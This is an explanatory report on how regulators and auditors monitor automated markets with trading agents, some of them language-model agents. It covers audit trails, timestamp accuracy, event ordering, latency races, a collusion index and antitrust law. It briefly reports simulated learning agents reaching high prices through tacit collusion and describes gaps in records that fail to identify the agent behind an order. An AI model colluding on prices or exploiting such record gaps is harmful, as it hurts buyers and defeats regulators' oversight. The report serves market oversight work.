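# Monitoring and auditing automated markets of autonomous agents: records, reconstruction and the detection of coordination

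## Automated markets and the three questions an auditor asks

In an automated market, computer programs choose most of the orders, prices or offers. Auditing one means working out what the programs did, why they did it and whether they acted together. Some programs now learn their own strategies, and others run on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take instructions in ordinary prose. Both make auditing harder, because no person wrote down the strategy the program followed.

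Here, an agent is a program that chooses its own orders, prices or offers in pursuit of a goal, whatever technique it uses. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, describes three waves of automation. First, electronic order books replaced the trading floor. Then trading firms began to compete on speed. Now language-model agents search for, negotiate over and pay for goods with little human involvement.

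### Three settings

Traders on an exchange send orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually at a stated price or better. The exchange keeps unfilled orders in an order book and fills those with the best price first, taking the earliest first when prices are equal. Suppose the book holds one offer to sell 100 shares at $20.02 and another to sell 200 at $20.03. An agent sends an order to buy 150 shares at up to $20.03. It gets 100 at $20.02 and 50 at $20.03, and each of these matches is an execution. If the first seller had withdrawn its offer before the agent's order arrived (a cancellation), the agent would have paid $20.03 per share for all 150.

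Many of the offers in a book come from market makers, traders that quote both a buying price and a slightly higher selling price and earn the gap between them. The gap also compensates them for the risk that, when news changes the value of a share, the fastest trader will trade at the old price before they can cancel their quotes. According to Aldridge, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s.

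In shops, hotels and petrol stations, each seller posts a price and the buyer decides whether to buy at that price. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give a small model of such a market. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values the two goods at random amounts between 0 and 1 and buys whichever leaves the larger surplus, or nothing. The sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55 when they compete, and about 0.60 and 0.66 when they collude. At these prices, collusion raises the sellers' combined profit by only 6 or 7 per cent, but it raises the share of buyers who buy nothing from about 28 to 40 per cent.

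In a negotiation, a buying agent and a selling agent exchange offers until they agree or give up. A buyer's agent might be authorized to pay up to $900 for a used machine, and the seller's agent to accept anything above $700. Any price in between benefits both, but neither side knows the other's limit, and each gains by hiding its own. Aldridge recounts Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that, when the two sides' private valuations overlap, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade while also keeping both sides honest, participation voluntary and the process free of subsidy. An auditor who finds that two agents walked away from a profitable deal therefore can't conclude from that alone that either agent malfunctioned.

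### Rules, learning and language models

A rule-based agent follows instructions that a programmer wrote, such as "cancel the quote if the index future falls by two ticks". A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, records the profit from each, and shifts towards the more profitable ones. Its designers choose the goal and the learning procedure, and training produces the strategy. A language-model agent receives a mandate in prose, along with market data, news and the results of any tools it has called, and generates its next action as text.

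The difference between following a rule and using judgement matters in law as well as in engineering. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, contrasts two instructions that an executive might give an agent about their employer's shares. "Keep my employer shares below 25%" is a formula of the kind that automated share plans have long used. An instruction to manage the exposure "prudently", taking tax and liquidity into account, leaves the agent to decide whether, when and how much to sell.

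Automated traders' reaction times differ by several orders of magnitude. High-frequency firms' races to reach a stale quote last microseconds, and the US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds to make these races matter less. A trained reinforcement-learning agent can be nearly as fast as these firms if its strategy is small enough to look up or compute quickly, although it may need a great many rounds of trading to learn it. A language model produces its answer piece by piece and may stop to fetch data, so a decision can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to minutes.

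An auditor can use this difference as a test. If one order follows another by 50 microseconds, the later one cannot be a language model's fresh response to the earlier one. Either a fast rule produced it, perhaps one that a language model had set up beforehand, or the two orders were unrelated.

### How much language-model agents trade today

The clearest public figures come from Robinhood, a US retail broker. It opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets Customers Use AI Agents for Trades and Card Payments* (2026) reported. One sample task was to check a portfolio for concentration and rebalance it. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts since the launch, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day. But a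 use may be only a price check, and the company did not publish the number of trades.

The same announcement introduced agents built into Robinhood's own app. The company's text said they were "coming soon" to eligible US customers, but Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, treated them as already released. They were in the app by the quarterly results call of 27 October, when Vlad Tenev, the chief executive, said agentic accounts held over $250 million in assets. That figure is provisional because it comes from a Chinese transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which garbles at least one other number, an expense forecast that runs from $675 million to $2.75 billion.

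These quantities are small relative to Robinhood's whole business. In its operating data for October, Robinhood (2026) listed 28.7 million funded customers and $395.9 billion in assets at the end of September. Agentic accounts equal about 0.5 per cent of customers in number and hold roughly 0.06 per cent of the assets. Even if agents traded the full $250 million every day, they would account for less than 2 per cent of daily share trading on Robinhood alone. The setting that requires customers to approve each trade is on by default, so a person still reviews an unknown part of this trading. The figures also cover only one retail broker and exclude any agents run by banks and trading firms. They are evidence that language-model agents trade real money in real markets, but not that these agents move prices.

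### What happened, why, and together or apart

An auditor asks three things of an automated market: what happened, why did each agent act, and did the agents coordinate?

To establish what happened, an auditor needs a list of the orders, cancellations and executions in their true sequence. Executions alone are not enough, because they leave out the orders that arrived too late to trade. Aquilina and colleagues, whose work Aldridge summarises, needed the London Stock Exchange's message data to measure speed races there, since a race cannot be seen in trade data that omit the losing orders.

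Even a perfect list of that kind may not show why a trade happened. In the Mondaq article's example, an executive's agent has a standing instruction to keep shares in the executive's employer below 25 per cent of a £1 million portfolio, and the shares are worth £250,000. The executive moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent does not monitor. The shares now make up 31 per cent of what the agent can see, so it sells. If the executive needed the cash for something else, they may have done nothing improper. If they knew that next week's results would be bad and moved the cash to trigger the sale, this may be insider dealing. The order and the execution are identical in both cases, so an auditor would need to examine the agent's inputs and why they were changed to tell the two apart.

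The question about coordination is whether agents' actions depend on one another, beyond each agent's reaction to the same information. Coordination is emergent if nobody instructed it. The usual innocent explanation for similar behaviour is common-cause alignment, in which agents act alike because they share a model, data or signals, without responding to one another. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which can all raise their prices on weeknights without watching one another, because each knows that demand is higher then.

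Language-model agents add new common causes of similar trades. Robinhood offers its customers models from several laboratories but makes one of them, OpenAI's GPT-Luna, free until the end of the year, and gives every agent the same default set of market data. It also plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat a task on schedule, such as checking the market every morning. Thousands of agents could then sell the same share at the same hour, linked only by their model, data and schedule. The effect on the price may be just as bad as if they had conspired, but the remedy would be different because there would be no arrangement to break up.

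### The collusion index

To say that prices are too high, an auditor needs to know what they would be under competition and what they would be under a cartel. The Nash price is the competitive benchmark: the price from which no seller gains by moving alone. The cartel price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. The collusion index places an observed outcome between the two:

collusion index = (observed profit − Nash profit) / (cartel profit − Nash profit)

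An index of 0 means the competitive outcome, and an index of 1 means a full cartel. Profit is the average across sellers.

Researchers mostly work with one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues made standard in 2020. Two sellers with a unit cost of 1 post prices at the same moment, round after round. If they charge p and r, the share of buyers who choose the first seller is

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1 ]

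where the 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. A lower price attracts more buyers, though never all of them, because buyers do not regard the two products as identical. The Nash price in this market is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. Suppose an auditor finds both sellers charging 1.70:

| Both sellers charge | Share of buyers, each | Profit, each | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
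| 1.47 (Nash price) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (cartel price) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 |

The calculation for the middle row is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.71. A price of 1.70 is halfway between the benchmarks but yields 71 per cent of the extra profit, because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the cartel price. An index computed from prices would be about 0.5, so it matters whether a study's index uses prices or profits.

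In the same market, a cartel price does not hold by itself, because each seller can profit by undercutting it. If one seller stays at 1.92 and the other cuts to 1.66, the second seller's profit rises about 22 per cent, from 0.337 to about 0.412, and the first seller's falls to about 0.200. Both sellers have this incentive in every round, so prices that stay high need an explanation. One possibility is enforcement, in which rivals respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable.

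The average profit in that round of undercutting is about 0.306, which gives an index of 0.72. Two sellers holding their prices at 1.70 produce almost the same index as a cartel during a round of undercutting, so the index measures an outcome but does not identify the conduct behind it. It also requires the auditor to know costs and demand. In a simulation the researcher sets both, but in a real market the seller knows its costs and the auditor generally has to estimate them. Hartline and colleagues point out that a seller can also price as though its costs were higher than they are.

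### Agreement and tacit collusion in law

In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an agreement. To an economist, this does much the same damage as a cartel, but US antitrust law treats the two very differently. Liability under the Sherman Act of 1890 is currently read to require an agreement, a reading that Hartline and colleagues call controversial. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process by which firms in a concentrated market come to share monopoly power because they recognise their common interests, and called it "not in itself unlawful". In 1939 and 1946, however, judges had found illegal collusion without any explicit agreement.

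Courts have had practical reasons for the narrower view. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish tacit collusion from a firm's independent decision to take its rivals into account, which any sensible firm does. Tacit collusion is also hard to remedy. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. A plaintiff can still win with circumstantial evidence, but needs more than parallel prices, such as evidence that tends to rule out independent action.

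This gap has become more pressing because learning agents in simulations have arrived at high prices without being instructed to collude, though other researchers dispute this finding. Two sellers whose agents learned separately have not met or exchanged messages, and an index of 0.71 would not by itself put either of them in breach of the Sherman Act. Their position is weaker if they get their agents from the same supplier. Hartline and colleagues, citing the economist Joseph Harrington, write that current standards already forbid a third party to coordinate sellers on an algorithm that it knows produces prices above the competitive level.

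Recent state laws build on that second situation. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits under the state's antitrust act easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several landlords. Neither statute outlaws high prices that separately trained agents reach without an agreement or a shared algorithm. An auditor's evidence of a message between sellers, or of a common supplier, can therefore matter more in court than any value of the index.

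## Recording orders: what market audit trails capture and omit

An audit trail is the time-stamped record of orders, changes, cancellations and trades that firms keep for regulators. The largest is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers US shares and share options. It grew out of the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in minutes, as CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* recounts. Gensler (2023), then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled that regulators had no consolidated order data readily available during the crash. Some exchanges kept their own audit trails, but these differed in scope, format and accuracy. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build a common audit trail.

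### One order through the CAT

Brokers and exchanges each report what they did with an order. They must report when they received or originated it, where they routed it, and every execution, modification and cancellation, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Suppose the order from the earlier example, to buy 150 shares at up to $20.03, comes from a customer's agent and reaches the exchange through a broker. With invented and much shortened identifiers, the reports would look like this:

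| Reported by | Event | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | New order to buy 150 shares | Order B7, customer's account code |
| Broker | Order routed to the exchange | Order B7, route R55 |
| Exchange | Routed order received | Route R55, order X901 |
| Exchange | 100 shares traded at $20.02 | Order X901, first seller's order X880 |
| Exchange | 50 shares traded at $20.03 | Order X901, second seller's order X893 |

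No identifier appears in all five reports. B7 links the first two, R55 links the second to the third, and X901 links the exchange's three reports. FINRA CAT, the company that operates the database, uses these shared identifiers to connect the reports in what the exchanges' plan calls a "daisy chain" and gives every report in the chain the same CAT-Order-ID. A regulator can then retrieve the order's whole history in one search. The execution reports also contain the sellers' order numbers, so the regulator can trace those orders back to the sellers' brokers in the same way.

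Two brokers might both use the number R55 on the same day, so the CAT matches orders on a linkage key, which combines the number with details such as the date, the security and the firms involved. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) has separate rules for linking routes between brokers and routes to exchanges. If either firm reports part of the key wrongly, the records don't link, and the regulator sees a customer order that appears never to have reached the exchange and an exchange order with no apparent customer. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025) shows firms how to report specific cases, starting with a broker's order for its own account that it routes to an exchange.

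Linking is weaker when one order serves many customers. Suppose an investment adviser's agent buys 10,000 shares in one order and then divides them among 40 clients. Rule 613 originally required a link from each execution to the accounts that received the shares. The exchanges asked for an exemption, which the SEC (2016) considered, and the plan approved later that year uses separate allocation reports that firms need not link to particular executions. An auditor who suspects that the agent gave its favourite client the cheapest shares has to match allocations to executions by security, date, price and quantity.

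The CAT also has a code for each customer, the CAT Customer ID, which lets a regulator follow that customer's trading across brokers and accounts. It has no such code for the program that chose the order. Three agents run by one customer all trade under the same code. If 10,000 customers run the same supplier's agent, their orders have 10,000 different codes and no identifier in common. To find out whether a burst of similar orders came from one agent product, the regulator would have to ask the brokers or the supplier.

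### How EU records identify an algorithm

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, closes part of this gap. One of its technical standards, RTS 24, requires each trading venue to keep a record of every order for five years and give it to the national regulator on request. The record's "investment decision within firm" field holds a code for the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. Its "execution within firm" field holds a code for the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, for example when to send the order and to which venue.

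Suppose an asset manager trades directly on a venue, using a language-model agent to pick shares and a rule-based program to split each purchase into small orders. The agent's identifying code goes in the first field and the splitting program's in the second. If the share price later jumps, an investigator can see whether the same agent chose all the purchases or several agents happened to use the same splitting program.

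The result is different for a retail customer who runs an agent at home and trades through a broker. Nobody within the broker made the investment decision, so the broker leaves the first field blank. Guidance on RTS 24 reproduced by Better Regulation, a compliance information service, makes every field mandatory and permits blanks only where a field is not relevant to the event. The blank is correct here, but the record identifies only the customer and perhaps the broker's execution program, and omits the agent that chose the trade. Such records would also omit the agents that Robinhood's customers connect to their accounts.

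Even when the field is completed, two firms that buy the same program from the same supplier will report different codes, because each firm makes up its own. The related transaction-reporting standard, RTS 22, requires a unique code for each set of computer code or trading strategy that makes up an algorithm. That works well for a program that changes only when an engineer edits it. But a reinforcement-learning agent that keeps learning after release can change its behaviour while its code stays the same, and so can an agent whose language model the supplier updates remotely. When a person and an algorithm both contribute to a decision, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, so a trader who approves an agent's proposals with a click could appear in the record as the decision-maker.

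A second standard, RTS 6, governs the firms that trade by algorithm. They must test their algorithms and log every material change to the software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also keep their own detailed order records for five years. An investigator can start with the algorithm code in the venue's record, go to the firm that assigned it and check whether the program changed shortly before the trades. This is a much better starting point than the CAT offers, although the change log doesn't show why the program bought a particular share.

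US futures exchanges use yet another system. CME Group's *New Order*, which lists the audit-trail fields for orders on the largest of them, requires an operator ID and a "manual order indicator". The indicator separates orders entered by hand from automated ones. The operator ID identifies the person or team in charge of the system, so an auditor knows whom to question about an automated order but may not know which of the team's programs sent it.

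### Less personal data, slower linkage and shorter retention

Three recent changes have reduced what regulators can get from the CAT, or how quickly they can get it.

The first is the end of personal-data reporting. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of US individuals. An order of January 2026 made both changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers, companies and authorised traders, and allowed the deletion of personal data already in the database. The customer codes remain, but a regulator who finds suspicious trading under one must now ask the brokers for the name, either manually or through an older system called electronic blue sheets.

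Linkage has also become slower. An interim version linking each order's reports was originally due by noon on the day after the trade, and the SEC later moved that deadline to 9 p.m. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in March, ended the daily interim version, which the operator now produces only at the SEC's request. The first routine linked history is therefore the final one, due at 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the trade, which for a Monday trade is usually the following Monday. This delay does little harm to an inquiry that takes months, but it means the CAT cannot be used to catch misbehaving agents the same day. Exchanges can monitor their own order feeds in real time, but each feed covers only one market.

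Some automated activity is never linked, including options market makers' quotes, which have been exempt from linking since December 2024. SEC staff calculated that the median daily count of options quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The CAT still stores market makers' quotes, but an auditor tracing one through its changes and cancellations must assemble that history separately.

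Finally, the operator may now delete order data older than three years. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) lists shorter retention among the March changes. To allow these changes, the SEC (2026) exempted the exchanges from Rule 17a-1, their general record-keeping rule. Three years is short for a study of learning agents. If an auditor suspects in 2030 that two agents learned to avoid competing during 2026, the CAT may no longer hold data from the period when their behaviour changed.

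### The dispute over cost, privacy and need

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the CAT to cost $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $248 million. Savings cut that to $228 million in May and $188 million in November, including $122 million for cloud hosting. The 2026 budget is $156 million. In November 2026, the SEC (2026) said that the changes so far had cut projected annual operating costs by over $100 million, which would put them below about $150 million.

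Much of the overrun came from trading volume. The 2016 plan was for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. Cloud fees barely changed between those years ($136 million and $135 million), so the cloud cost per million events fell from about $1.25 to $0.88. These figures suggest that the operator became more efficient, but that the original estimate was for a much smaller system. They also suggest that agents that send and cancel many orders will make the record more expensive, even if they seldom trade.

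Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the consolidated audit trail (CAT). In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement, which Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* describes as a win for the trading firm Citadel Securities. The replacement arrangement was challenged in March 2026. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from SIFMA, the trade association for brokers and banks, blames the cost overruns on flawed governance and "insular decision making". FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body and the parent of the CAT's operator, accepts part of this criticism. Its letter to the SEC (FINRA, 2026) strongly supported the review and agreed that funding and governance "merit revisiting".

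The privacy objection is that the government should not hold a record of what every investor buys and sells, and that such a database is an obvious target for hackers. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) raised the personal data and cybersecurity risks with the SEC's chairman in February. Removing names answers much of this objection but not all of it, because a thief who already knew of one distinctive trade could use it to find the customer's code and then read the rest of that customer's trading.

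Without the CAT, regulators would have to rely on blue sheets, which contain only executed trades. If an agent spoofed the market by placing a large sell order to drive the price down, buying 150 shares cheaply and then cancelling the sell order, the blue sheets would show only an ordinary purchase of 150 shares. The CAT would show both orders. The SEC has also cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which someone trades ahead of an order they know is coming. FINRA retired its older audit trail in 2021, and the CAT is now the only source of order-level data across US share and options markets. The case for making it cheaper is strong, but abolishing it, as the conservative policy manifesto Project 2025 proposed, would leave regulators with less data than they had in 2010.

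The SEC has chosen to keep the CAT. In April 2026 it asked whether the system's scope, funding, security and ownership should change, and on 20 November it proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take direct control. A new Rule 17a-26 would require exchanges and brokers to report to the SEC or a company it designates, and Congress would fund the system. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX among the supporters of congressional funding. Comments are open until 25 January 2027.

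Investors may not notice a difference in what they pay. The law firm Katten points out that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which are likely to pass them on to brokers and customers. Katten also notes that firms would need written procedures for correcting errors, reviewed at least once a year, instead of having to meet the present numerical compliance thresholds. They would have to keep their own copies of what they report for at least three years. Rules on synchronising clocks would continue and would cover the exchanges more fully. But firms would report "substantially the same information" as they do today, so the proposal would not add a field for the agent or model behind an order.

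### What a complete order record leaves out

Even if every firm reported perfectly, an order record would begin only when somebody sent an order. In the Mondaq article's example of the executive who moved cash where an agent couldn't see it, the CAT would contain the agent's sale and its route to the exchange, but not the account balance the agent saw, its standing instruction, or the transfer that triggered the sale.

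Market audit trails also omit the model version and the alternatives that an agent considered. If an agent compares five shares and buys one, the market's record contains only that order. If it buys none, the record contains nothing, although a decision not to trade can matter a great deal when an auditor suspects that agents are avoiding competition. Only the agent's owner or supplier could have kept this material, in a decision record of the agent's inputs, settings and stated reasons.

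CAT reporting rules also exempt certain spoken exchanges on trading floors and some replies to electronic requests for quotes, where the requester cannot accept the reply immediately. Two agents could therefore bargain over a large options trade through several rounds of provisional quotes and leave only the final deal in the CAT.

The CAT does not cover futures, bonds, currencies or cryptocurrencies, which have separate records or none. Suppose an agent buys a fund that tracks the US share market and simultaneously sells share-index futures on CME. The CAT shows a large bet that shares will rise, while CME's records show a large bet that they will fall. Together the trades are nearly neutral, and the agent is probably profiting from a small gap between the two prices. To see this, an investigator has to match the customer code in the CAT to the operator ID in CME's records. Neither system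 contains the other's identifier, so the investigator needs names from the firms.

### Markets without a common trail

Online shops do not report their price changes to anything like the CAT. A retailer may log them, but it chooses what to log and how long to keep the records. Outsiders usually collect prices by visiting the website at intervals, which can hide the order in which prices changed. Suppose one shop raises a price at 10:02 and its rival follows at 10:09. A program that checks both sites every 15 minutes finds the old prices at 10:00 and the new ones at 10:15. The increases look simultaneous, so the auditor can't tell which shop followed the other or whether both reacted to a supplier's announcement. The program also can't record how many units each shop sold, and if a shop shows different customers different prices, it records only the price it was shown.

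Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report price changes to a unit of the national competition authority within minutes. These reports give researchers an unusually good record of which station changed its price first, but do not identify the software that set the price.

When two agents negotiate privately, the only records are those each side keeps. In the earlier example of the used machine, an auditor who has both agents' logs can compare the messages and learn both sides' price limits. If the seller deletes its log, the buyer's log still contains the offers but not the seller's limit, so the auditor can't establish whether a deal was possible. There is also no third party, like the exchange in the CAT example, whose report would expose a missing or altered message. A platform that carried the messages and kept copies could fill this role.

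Public blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, let anyone see completed transactions, including the amounts and the addresses that sent and received them. If a trading program runs on the blockchain itself, anyone can also inspect its code, which the CAT does not let regulators do. But an address does not identify its owner, and one owner can create thousands of addresses. If two addresses repeatedly trade with each other, they may belong to two agents that favour each other or to one person who wants the market to look busy. Investigators can sometimes identify an owner when money passes through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. However, trades within such an exchange update the company's private accounts and may never appear on the blockchain.

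## Ordering events in time and reconstructing a market disruption

After collecting the order records, an auditor has to put the events in sequence. Each broker and exchange timestamps its records with its own clock, and no two clocks agree exactly. When agents react within microseconds, even a small difference between clocks can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

### Resolution and accuracy

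A timestamp's resolution is the smallest unit of time it records, and a clock's accuracy is how close it runs to the true time. Suppose a firm stamps an order 10:00:00.123456789. The resolution is a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. But if the firm's clock is 40 milliseconds slow, the order left at about 10:00:00.163, and the last six digits are useless for comparing it with another firm's orders. Those digits still help in comparing the order with the firm's own other orders, because the same error affects them all.

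Regulators set separate limits for the two. They measure accuracy against Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which for the CAT means the time kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Regime and clock | Largest permitted error | Unit of the timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| CAT, exchanges | 100 microseconds | 1 millisecond or finer |
| CAT, brokers | 50 milliseconds | 1 millisecond or finer |
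| CAT, orders handled manually | 1 second | 1 second or finer |
| EU, venues that respond within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| EU, slower venues | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer |
| EU, firms using high-frequency techniques | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| EU, voice trading and negotiated deals | 1 second | 1 second or finer |

The EU's limits used to be in RTS 25, another of the MiFID II technical standards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) replaced it, and the new clock rules have applied since 2 March 2026. High-frequency firms' clocks may still be off by up to 100 microseconds, but their timestamps must now use units of 0.1 microseconds instead of 1 microsecond. The UK kept the old standard when it left the EU, and Better Regulation's copy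 of the UK text has the 1-microsecond unit.

EU venues and their members must also know exactly where in their systems they apply timestamps, and show that this point stays the same. One firm might stamp an order when its program decides to trade, and another when the message leaves the building 2 milliseconds later. If a firm switched from the first method to the second without telling anyone, an auditor would think its agent had become slower. Firms may use satellite time but must correct for any offset from UTC. GPS time is currently 18 seconds ahead of UTC, so if a firm forgot this correction, every timestamp in its record would be 18 seconds ahead.

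These limits do not apply to the home computer of a retail customer whose agent trades through a broker. The computer's clock may be off by a second or more, and the only record of when the agent saw a price takes its time from that clock.

### When two clocks cannot settle the order

Suppose broker A stamps a cancellation at 10:00:00.000 and broker B stamps a purchase at 10:00:00.080. Each clock may be up to 50 milliseconds fast or slow. The cancellation could have happened as late as 10:00:00.050 and the purchase as early as 10:00:00.030, so B may have acted first even though its stamp is later.

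If B's stamp were 10:00:00.120, the purchase could not have happened before 10:00:00.070, so A must have acted first. An auditor can determine the order from the timestamps only when they differ by more than the sum of the two permitted errors. That sum is 100 milliseconds for two US brokers and 200 microseconds for two high-frequency firms in the EU. The earlier test for language models relied on a gap of 50 microseconds, so an auditor can use it only if the same clock stamped both orders.

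An auditor can often estimate how far off a clock was. Suppose a broker and an exchange logged the same two messages, with these times after 10:00:00:

| Message | Time sent | Time received |
|---|---|---|
| Order, from broker to exchange | .040 (broker's clock) | .010 (exchange's clock) |
| Acknowledgement, from exchange to broker | .012 (exchange's clock) | .046 (broker's clock) |

The order appears to arrive 30 milliseconds before it left. The exchange's clock is accurate to a tenth of a millisecond, so the broker's clock must be at least 30 milliseconds fast. The acknowledgement cannot have reached the broker before .012, but the broker stamped it .046, so the broker's clock is at most 34 milliseconds fast. Subtracting 32 milliseconds from the broker's other timestamps around that time reduces their possible error from 50 milliseconds to about 2. Clocks drift, so the auditor has to repeat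 the calculation at intervals.

### Sequence numbers and "happened before"

An auditor may not need clocks to order events on a single exchange. The exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, handles messages one at a time and can number them in that order. Suppose it handles a seller's cancellation of an offer as message 5,001 and an agent's order to buy the offered shares as message 5,002. The agent cannot buy those shares, even if both messages have the same timestamp. The numbers also expose missing records, which timestamps cannot do. An auditor who has messages 5,002 and 5,004 but not 5,003 knows that a record is missing.

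A sequence number shows the order in which the engine handled two messages, but not the order in which the agents made their decisions. An agent in another city may decide first but have its message arrive second. Messages that enter the exchange through different gateways can also change order before they reach the engine. Each engine numbers only its own messages, so message 5,002 on one exchange may be earlier or later than message 5,001 on another.

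To connect records across firms, the auditor can use a relation from computer science. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined "happened before" with three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. Sending a message happened before receiving it.
3. If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

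In the earlier example of one order's path through the CAT, the broker received the customer's order before routing it, and the exchange received it before executing it. The customer's decision therefore happened before the trade, regardless of the times on the three clocks. Lamport called two events concurrent if no chain of messages connects them in either direction. They may have occurred minutes apart, but neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

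This makes the relation useful for questions about coordination. Suppose two sellers' agents raise their prices, and complete message logs show that neither had learned of the other's increase. Neither was responding to the other's increase, so the auditor should look for a common cause or an earlier arrangement. If one agent had received the other's new price before raising its own, it could have been responding, but it may also have ignored the message. Lamport also warned about channels outside the system. In his example, a person sends a request from one computer and then telephones a friend, who sends a request from another. The system may place the friend's request first because it has no record of the call.

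Agents that negotiate privately can build this ordering into their messages with a counter that Lamport called a logical clock. Each agent adds one to its counter at every event and sends the current number with each message. A recipient whose counter is lower moves it past the number received. If a buyer's agent sends an offer numbered 5 when the seller's counter is at 2, the seller records the receipt as 6. An event that influenced another always has the lower number. However, an event with a lower number did not necessarily influence a later-numbered one, because unrelated events are numbered too.

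### Measuring latency races

In the latency races mentioned earlier, firms compete to reach a quote that news has made out of date. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $20.03 when the index future jumps. Firm A's order arrives first and buys the shares. Firm B's order arrives 6 microseconds later and expires because no shares are left. The market maker's request to cancel the quote arrives 3 microseconds after that, and the exchange rejects it. The public order book shows one ordinary purchase, and only the exchange's message records show that three firms were racing.

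Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used such records from the London Stock Exchange, covering about nine weeks of messages from 2015 for the shares in the FTSE 350 index. They counted an event as a race if at least two firms tried to act on the same quote and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the later firm to have been reacting to the outcome of the earlier message. The researchers set this time limit by adding the time the exchange took to process and answer the first message to the fastest reaction in the data, about 29 microseconds.

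The average share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The average race lasted 79 microseconds, and the most common duration was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up only about 42 milliseconds a day for a typical share, but they accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of both wins and losses. The researchers estimated that the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the amount traded, or 5p per £1,000.

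The figures depend on the length of the interval the researchers allowed, and they cover one exchange more than a decade ago. The method also misses races between firms trying to reach quotes on different exchanges. Still, the durations show that the legal clock limits help little with the fastest trading. Two EU firms can both comply and have clocks 200 microseconds apart, more than twice the length of an average race. Aldridge treats the races as a cost of continuous trading, but they can also mislead an auditor. Several firms sending almost identical orders within microseconds can look like a coordinated attack on the market maker when each is responding separately to the same news.

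### Reconstructing the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

When one firm's faulty software causes trouble, as Knight Capital's did in 2012, investigators can start with that firm, but in a wider disruption they may not know where to start. The Flash Crash is the best-documented example of a wider disruption, and the work on it falls into five steps: collect the records, align them in time, classify the participants, track their positions and test the explanations.

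The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted minutes, and much of the evidence about it concerns the E-mini, a CME futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, published a preliminary report on 18 May. Their main report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

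The futures records were easier to collect than the share records, because all E-mini trading took place on CME, whose audit trail identified the account on each side of a trade. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and the SEC has since said that combining the sources available at the time was slow, complex and prone to error. The investigators also interviewed trading firms, because the records could show that a firm's quotes had disappeared but not why the firm had withdrawn them.

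The second step was to put everything on one timeline (all times are Eastern):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A large investor starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
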